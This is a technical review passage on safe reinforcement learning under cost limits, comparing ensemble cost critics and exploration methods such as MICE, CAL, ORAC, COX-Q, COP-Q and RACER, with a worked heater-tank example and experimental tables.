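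The safe policy must stay strictly below the limit from the states where episodes begin, and the agent must be able to return to those states. This is a further difficulty, because a working tank has no natural episodes that reset it. The proofs also assume that the task never changes, so they don't cover heater wear.

Controllers with continuous states and actions usually estimate cost with neural networks. A pseudo-count can set the width of an interval around such an estimate, but none of these theorems guarantees that the true cost lies within that interval.

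## Keeping within a cost limit with ensembles of cost critics

Neural cost critics tend to underestimate cost because training favours actions with low estimated costs. Gao and colleagues measured this bias in 2025. At various points in training, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and subtracted that average from the critic's estimate. They tested two standard algorithms, the PID-controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Both algorithms consistently and substantially underestimated the cost in several simulated environments.

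Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) had made the same comparison in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with 100 episodes per measurement. They tested SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to SAC. Its cost estimates were also far too low, and its policies often broke the limit. SAC-Lag is off-policy and reuses old data, which makes estimation harder. But discarding old data doesn't solve the problem, because CPO also underestimated cost even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from data the current policy has just collected.

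For an action with a 20% chance of overheating the tank, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 episodes and 0.013 with 1,000. High's error was 0.04, so only the 1,000-episode test would reliably detect an error that small.

### Remembering where accidents happened

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, raises the cost estimates near states where the agent has had accidents. It works as follows:

1. Store the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost.
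2. Multiply each stored state by a fixed random matrix. This gives a shorter list of numbers, f(s), and roughly preserves the distances between states.
3. For each new state, find the k nearest stored states and add up their similarities to it. The experiments used k = 10.
4. Take the square root of the sum, scale it and add it to the cost of the present step.

The similarity of two states at distance l and the resulting extra cost are

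K = ξ/(l² + ξ) and c_I = √( Σ K )

with ξ = 0.001. A stored state identical to the present one has a similarity of 1, so the sum is a pseudo-count of earlier accidents in this state. If all ten neighbours are at the same distance, the values before scaling are:

| Distance | Pseudo-count | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The cost critic's target becomes c + βc_I + γQ(s′,a′), where β sets the weight of the extra cost.

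Here a high count signals danger, which reverses its usual meaning. A low count can mean that the state is safe or that the agent has never been near it. Boost's two lucky tries leave nothing in the memory, so MICE would raise Boost's cost only if other actions had overheated the tank from similar states. The extra cost also depends only on the state, so it can differ between Boost and Low only if they lead to different states.

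MICE adjusts β after each update so that the extra cost doesn't make the agent permanently too cautious:

β ← max( γⁿ( β − αε/c_I ), 0 )

Here n is the number of updates, α is the step size and ε is the critic's estimate minus the true cost, which the algorithm approximates from recent runs. If the estimate is too low, ε is negative and the term in brackets grows. With α = 0.1 and c_I = 0.5, an error of −0.35 adds 0.07 to that term. The factor γⁿ makes the extra cost fade so that the estimates can converge to the true values. With γ = 0.99, the factor is below 1% after 500 updates, so the protection almost disappears even if the critic still underestimates the cost.

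Gao and colleagues also proved that after an update, the policy's expected cost is at most

d − I + √(2φ) γA/(1−γ)²

where I is the expected discounted sum of the extra costs and φ limits how far the policy may move. A is the largest average change in cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. The bound is lower than CPO's by I. But with γ = 0.9, φ = 0.01 and A = 0.1, the last term is 1.27, more than six times the tank's limit. The proof also treats the cost values as exact, so it doesn't cover the underestimation that MICE is meant to correct.

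The experimental evidence is stronger. Gao and colleagues trained agents on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds and 10 million steps. In the running tasks, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In the navigation tasks, it broke the limit much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Its cost estimates were also close to the average costs over 1,000 episodes.

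In another test, they replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. Raising every estimate by the same amount is therefore a poor substitute for raising the estimates near known dangers.

### Adding a margin for disagreement

MICE needs accidents, or recordings of them, before it can raise an estimate. An ensemble can do so earlier if its critics disagree. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CAL, trains several cost critics on the same data with different starting weights. Its cost estimate, Q⁺, is their mean plus k times their disagreement. Wu and colleagues used k = 0.5 in two tasks they examined closely. With this k, the tank's Q⁺ values are 0.10 for Low, 0.18 for High, 0.05 for Boost and 0.19 for Drain. All four are below the limit of 0.2, although Boost's true cost is 0.40 and Drain's is 0.22. CAL limits the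 policy's average cost instead of checking each action, but an error like Boost's lowers the estimate of that average too.

A larger k makes the policy safer but can exclude good policies that are actually within the limit. CAL therefore tries to reduce the disagreement itself by keeping the policy steady, so that new data accumulate around it. It replaces the multiplier λ in the policy update with

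λ̃ = max( 0, λ − κ(d − Q⁺) )

where Q⁺ is now the policy's average upper estimate. For example, with λ = 10 and κ = 100, the penalty rises to 15 as soon as Q⁺ reaches 0.25 and falls to 5 when Q⁺ is 0.15. An ordinary multiplier would take many updates to change that much. This technique, the augmented Lagrangian method, comes from numerical optimisation.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, setting k = 0 made the agent break the limit much more often, and in two navigation tasks its final policy still exceeded the limit. Setting κ = 0 made reward and cost oscillate severely. Using more critics generally reduced cost, but the benefit was clear only in the hardest of three tasks.

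The margin was sometimes too small when it mattered most. In a navigation task where costs were rare, CAL's upper estimate was below the true cost early in training. The critics had too few examples of costs to learn from, and adding a multiple of their disagreement didn't raise the estimate enough.

Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a real advertising platform, where it bid for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. They updated the policy once a week, and the constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 2.4 times as much in payments as the best of four other methods. It also had the lowest violation rate, at 17.3% compared with 19.5% for the next best. A 17.3% violation rate may be tolerable in advertising, but a physical plant would need far fewer violations.

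*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) updates the multiplier from the costs of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimates, so an underestimate by the critic can't directly reduce the penalty. However, the policy still uses the critic to choose actions, and the multiplier rises only after costs have occurred.

Their algorithm adds random noise to the training of its reward critics to make them differ. The same noise made the cost estimates inaccurate and led to violations of the cost limit, so the algorithm uses only one cost critic and has no disagreement between critics on cost. That critic predicts a distribution of costs, and the agent limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. The algorithm had the lowest cost in seven of ten simulated tasks.

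### Exploring optimistically

Pessimistic cost estimates can stop an agent from discovering that an unfamiliar action is safe. Several methods therefore use a cautious policy for the final controller and a more exploratory one to collect data.

They build on optimistic actor-critic, which Kamil Ciosek and colleagues published in 2019 for tasks without a cost limit. The policy's output is a normal distribution of actions with mean μ and covariance Σ. To explore, the agent moves the mean to

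μ_E = μ + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

where g is the gradient of the optimistic reward estimate with respect to the action. The number δ limits how much the two distributions can differ, measured by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the action is a single heater setting with standard deviation σ, the shift is √(2δ)σ towards the higher estimate. With δ = 0.5, this is one standard deviation, however steep the estimate is.

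McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, added costs to this method. Their algorithm, ORAC, explores in the direction that increases

Q_r⁺ − λ̄Q_c⁻

where Q_r⁺ is an optimistic (high) reward estimate, Q_c⁻ is an optimistic (low) cost estimate and λ̄ is an adjusted multiplier. It equals λ − (d − Q_c⁻), or zero if that is negative, so cost counts for less when the optimistic estimate is below the limit.

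In the tank example, subtracting one deviation from the mean cost gives 0.05 for High and 0.04 for Drain. The critics' estimates differ most for these two actions, and a pessimistic check would reject both. The agent learns about them by trying them, which may sometimes overheat the tank.

ORAC's final policy is cautious in a different way, by limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. McCarthy and colleagues illustrate how this differs from limiting the average cost with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always costs 4. With a limit of 5 and a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit, but the average of its worst 5% of outcomes is 20, which is above it.

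The comparison algorithm, WCSAC, limits CVaR without optimistic exploration. It settled on the long route in six of ten training runs, while ORAC did so in all ten. When the chance of a guard was 10%, WCSAC succeeded in three runs and ORAC in eight. An ordinary agent that limited only average cost never chose the long route.

The gains were smaller in more complex tasks. On a navigation task with buttons and a cost limit of 10, the average cost over the worst half of episodes was 9.6 with ORAC and 11.9 with WCSAC, while rewards were about the same. In a simulated building with power cuts, ORAC earned more reward at a slightly higher cost, and both methods stayed within the limit. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for a safe policy at deployment but doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

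### COX-Q: limiting the exploration step

COX-Q, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, tries to keep costs within the limit during data collection as well. The tank's limit on individual actions comes from their paper. COX-Q starts with the shift used in optimistic actor-critic, then changes its direction and length.

**Choosing a direction.** If the estimated cost is within the limit, the agent follows the gradient of the optimistic reward estimate, g_r. If the cost is over the limit, it starts with g_r − λg_c, where g_c is the gradient of the optimistic cost estimate. This direction can still increase cost if the reward gradient is large. COX-Q therefore finds the nearest direction g that satisfies

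g_rᵀΣg ≥ 0 and g_cᵀΣg ≤ 0

so that, to a first approximation, the estimated reward doesn't fall and the estimated cost doesn't rise.

Suppose the tank also has a pump, so an action consists of heater power and water flow. Let Σ be the identity matrix and λ = 1. Reward rises by 4 per unit of power and 1 per unit of flow, while cost rises by 2 per unit of power and falls by 1 per unit of flow. The initial direction is (4, 1) − (2, −1) = (2, 2), which would raise the cost by 2×2 − 1×2 = 2. COX-Q removes the part that raises it:

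(2, 2) − (2/5) × (2, −1) = (1.2, 2.4)

The agent now increases the flow more than the power, so the estimated reward still rises while the estimated cost stays the same. If heater power were the only control, any change that raised the reward would also raise the cost, so the agent would not shift its action.

**Choosing a length.** Let s be the increase in the critics' mean cost per unit of step length. If s is negative, the agent takes the full step. If s is positive, it uses only the remaining budget:

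step = min( full step, (d − m)/s )

or zero if the mean cost m is already above d. High has a mean cost of 0.14, which leaves a budget of 0.06. If the cost rises by 0.3 per unit, the agent can move at most 0.2 units. But High's true cost is 0.18, so this step would bring the true cost to 0.24. The rule has no margin for disagreement, so it can't limit the true cost unless the mean estimate is accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't effectively control costs when the estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

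The agent should also shrink the maximum step when recent costs are above the limit and enlarge it when they are below. The paper's formula does the opposite if read literally, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.

To apply a limit on an episode's total cost to Q-values, COX-Q converts it to a discounted limit:

d = d_episode × (1 − γᵀ) / ( T(1 − γ) )

where T is the number of steps in an episode. With γ = 0.975, a limit of 10 over 400 steps becomes a Q-value limit of about 1.0. This conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode.

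Li and colleagues trained COX-Q on four simulated robots with speed limits, using ten random seeds for each robot. COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below the cost limit in the middle and late phases of training. A version that used ORAC's exploration had higher training costs.

The driving task was harder, but the experiment was less thorough. Li and colleagues trained five methods for 512,000 steps in each of three simulated traffic situations, then tested each policy in 2,000 drives. PPO-PID is an on-policy method with a PID-controlled multiplier. The version of ORAC they tested had the same type of critic as COX-Q, so comparing the two mainly tests exploration.

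| Method | Collisions, overtaking | Collisions, intersection | Collisions, T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-PID | 331 | 183 | 195 |
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 33 | 55 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 |

The numbers of unsafe events during training, meaning collisions and driving off the road, were:

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
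| PPO-PID | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 |
| SAC-Lag | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 |
| ORAC | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC. ORAC's low number of collisions when overtaking is misleading, because ORAC ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 drives, whereas COX-Q never did. But CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three situations, so a designer who trains on a real vehicle might prefer CAL even though it had more collisions after training.

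Li and colleagues trained each method only once per situation, with the same random seed. A second run might change the methods' ranking, particularly where the counts are close. Even if training runs did not vary, the difference between 12 and 18 collisions in 2,000 drives could be due to chance.

The cost limit was 0.01 per drive and each accident cost 10. At the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions and drove off the road twice, so its average cost was 0.07, seven times the limit. Li and colleagues chose a nearly impossible limit so that reward and cost would often conflict. Since the estimated cost stayed above the limit throughout training, the formula for spending the remaining budget was hardly used. They also switched off the correction from recent costs. The driving results are therefore evidence for COX-Q's choice of direction, but not for its control of a cost budget.

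### Critics that agree too much

Li and colleagues caution that COX-Q's critics may give similar predictions even on unfamiliar inputs, which would make their uncertainty estimate less reliable. The critics predict quantiles of future reward and cost. To calculate a target, the algorithm pools and sorts the quantiles of all the critics, and in some tasks it then drops the lowest cost quantiles to counter underestimation. This makes training more stable, but every critic learns from the same pooled values, which could make their predictions too similar.

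They raise this as a possibility and didn't measure it, but theory supports the concern, since Ghasemipour and colleagues had shown that critics with a shared target don't carry their disagreement back from later steps. The harm depends on where COX-Q uses the disagreement. In exploration, false agreement makes the agent explore less, and the step length doesn't depend on disagreement. But in the navigation tasks, COX-Q also updates the policy and the multiplier with a pessimistic cost estimate, and false agreement shrinks that estimate's safety margin.

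One remedy they suggest is random prior functions. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and ControlEwork* (Li, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) combined them with bootstrapping for a simulated car at intersections without traffic lights. Its critics are reward critics that predict the distribution of returns. The priors solve only half of the problem, because all the critics still learn towards the average of the ensemble's next-step estimates.

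The car uses the uncertainty to adjust a safety filter, which corrects an action if it would bring the car too close to another vehicle. The filter becomes stricter as uncertainty rises, so the system doesn't need a single threshold for switching to a fallback. But the uncertainty measure adds the randomness of bad outcomes to the critics' disagreement, so familiar but unpredictable traffic can also make the filter stricter.

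### COP-Q: estimating reward and safety together

The methods so far estimate the uncertainty of reward and cost separately. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, June 2026) also uses the correlation between them. If the critics that predict less safety also predict more reward, the reward and safety estimates are unlikely to both be too high, so subtracting a full margin from each would be too pessimistic.

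COP-Q treats the safety and reward estimates as a pair. It calculates the covariance matrix C of the pair across the critics and factors it as C = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal (the Cholesky factor). With σ_c and σ_r for the deviations of safety and reward, and ρ for their correlation, its rows are

(σ_c, 0) and (ρσ_r, σ_r√(1 − ρ²))

The cautious estimate is the critics' mean minus βLu, where β sets the amount of caution and u is the vector of the two objectives' weights, scaled to length 1. Safety is the first objective, so the only uncertainty that affects the amount subtracted from its estimate is its own.

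Suppose that a higher safety value is better, and that the deviations are 0.1 for safety and 2 for reward with a correlation of −0.6. The rows of L are then (0.1, 0) and (−1.2, 1.6). Equal weights scaled to length 1 are both 0.707, which gives:

| Correlation | Deducted from safety | Deducted from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07β | 1.41β |
| −0.6 | 0.07β | 0.28β |

The correlation reduces the deduction from reward by 80% and leaves the safety margin unchanged. If the correlation is below −0.71, the deduction is negative, so the "cautious" reward estimate is higher than the critics' mean.

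COP-Q uses only three critics, the minimum for estimating the covariance of two objectives, so its estimate of their correlation is very noisy. If the true correlation is zero and the errors are normally distributed, the measured correlation falls below −0.71 a quarter of the time. Errors in the estimated correlation partly average out over many training targets, but the estimate for any one state and action is unreliable.

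With a cost limit, the signs change because a higher cost is worse. The weights become −λ for cost and 1 for reward, again scaled to length 1. The same correlation of −0.6 would then increase the deduction from reward to 1.98β when λ = 1, and only a positive correlation between reward and cost reduces it. The margin added to the cost estimate is

βσ_c λ/√(1 + λ²)

which is almost βσ_c when λ = 10, but only a tenth of that when λ = 0.1 and nothing when λ = 0. If the critics underestimate cost and the multiplier falls, the safety margin shrinks along with it. A designer could avoid this by giving the cost estimate a fixed margin.

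Li and colleagues tested COP-Q on four simulated robots for which a fall ended the episode. They used ten random seeds and counted the falls in 1,000 test episodes:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate for each objective, joint critics | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Separate critics for each objective | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Critic with the lowest weighted total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
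| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The humanoid had the strongest correlation, −0.41, and by far the largest improvement. For the other three robots, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.05, and the differences from the best alternative were small. This fits the explanation, but the other methods' humanoids fell in over 90% of episodes, so they had barely learned to walk. Much of the improvement may therefore come from faster learning.

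In tasks with a cost limit, COP-Q earned more reward than CAL while keeping costs below or close to the limit. It also matched ORAC's reward in three of the four navigation tasks.

### When costs are rare

Cost signals that are nearly always zero, like the tank's, cause trouble for all three of the recent ensemble methods. CAL's upper estimate was too low early in a task with rare costs. COP-Q's safety signal in the robot tests included forward speed as well as staying upright. When Li and colleagues reduced it to 1 for upright and 0 for fallen, the critics' safety estimates became too similar to give a stable covariance. COP-Q lost its safety advantage over separate critics, and training was erratic for the hopper and the humanoid.

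The COX-Q experiments point to the same cause. In the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues compared agents with no optimistic exploration, ORAC's exploration and COX-Q's exploration, all using the same critics. All three performed about equally well. The critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agents broke the limit in both training and testing. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, biased cost estimates limit safety more than the exploration rule does.

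The evidence for the bias is good, since CAL showed it in a similar task. The evidence that exploration matters less is weaker, because COX-Q and ORAC explored in almost the same way. Their exploration rarely differed because reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps. An exploration rule that differed more might have had a larger effect.

Rare costs are hard to learn. If one stored transition in 1,000 has a cost, a training batch of 256 contains no costs 77% of the time. Most updates then push the estimates towards zero unless the next step's estimate is already high. Li and colleagues suggest choosing transitions with large prediction errors more often (prioritised replay), which would train the critics on the rare costs more frequently. Prioritised replay can't help with Boost, because Boost was tried twice and produced no cost either time.

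Another option is to use a cost that gives earlier warning, such as how close the tank is to overheating. In the driving tests, costs based on the time to a possible collision sped up early learning, but the final policies were worse than with a simple cost for accidents. Li and colleagues suspect that such measures cover only some kinds of danger. When they gave driving off the road a lower cost than a collision, the car sometimes left the road on purpose instead of learning to avoid other vehicles. A temperature-based cost for the tank would need checking for similar problems, because the agent will minimise the cost as the designer defined it.

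### Testing on a physical car

All the COX-Q and COP-Q results come from simulations, but the earlier *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a real one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground. RACER has no separate cost critic or cost limit. Instead, a crash or rollover lowers the return, and the agent maximises the average of its lowest predicted returns.

RACER pools the predictions of an ensemble of distributional critics before taking the worst part of the distribution. Suppose one of five critics predicts a 20% chance of a crash and the others predict none. The pooled chance is 4%, so crashes make up 40% of the worst tenth of outcomes. Averaging the critics' separate worst tenths would give only 20%, because four of the five contain no crashes.

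For a crash-or-no-crash outcome, however, the pooled result depends only on the average prediction. Five critics that all predict a 4% risk produce the same 40%. The method gives a small risk more weight, but it doesn't distinguish a well-established risk from one that only a single critic predicts.

RACER also limits the car's speed at first. It raises the limit only while the critics predict that higher speeds improve the worst part of the returns. The results on the physical car were:

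| Measure | Ordinary SAC | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Final average speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

The car became faster and had fewer failures (two against four), but that difference is too small to establish a lower failure rate. Simulations with five training runs provide better evidence. On flat ground, RACER averaged 69 failures, compared with 287 for ordinary SAC. Removing RACER's treatment of epistemic uncertainty raised its average to 122, and removing the gradual speed limit raised it to 108, so both parts helped.

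The speed limit works because the designer knew that driving slowly was safe. The tank's operator could likewise start with a low maximum heater power and raise it gradually. But RACER only reduces failures and doesn't keep them below a chosen limit. Stachowicz and Levine say that eliminating failures would probably require more knowledge of the task.
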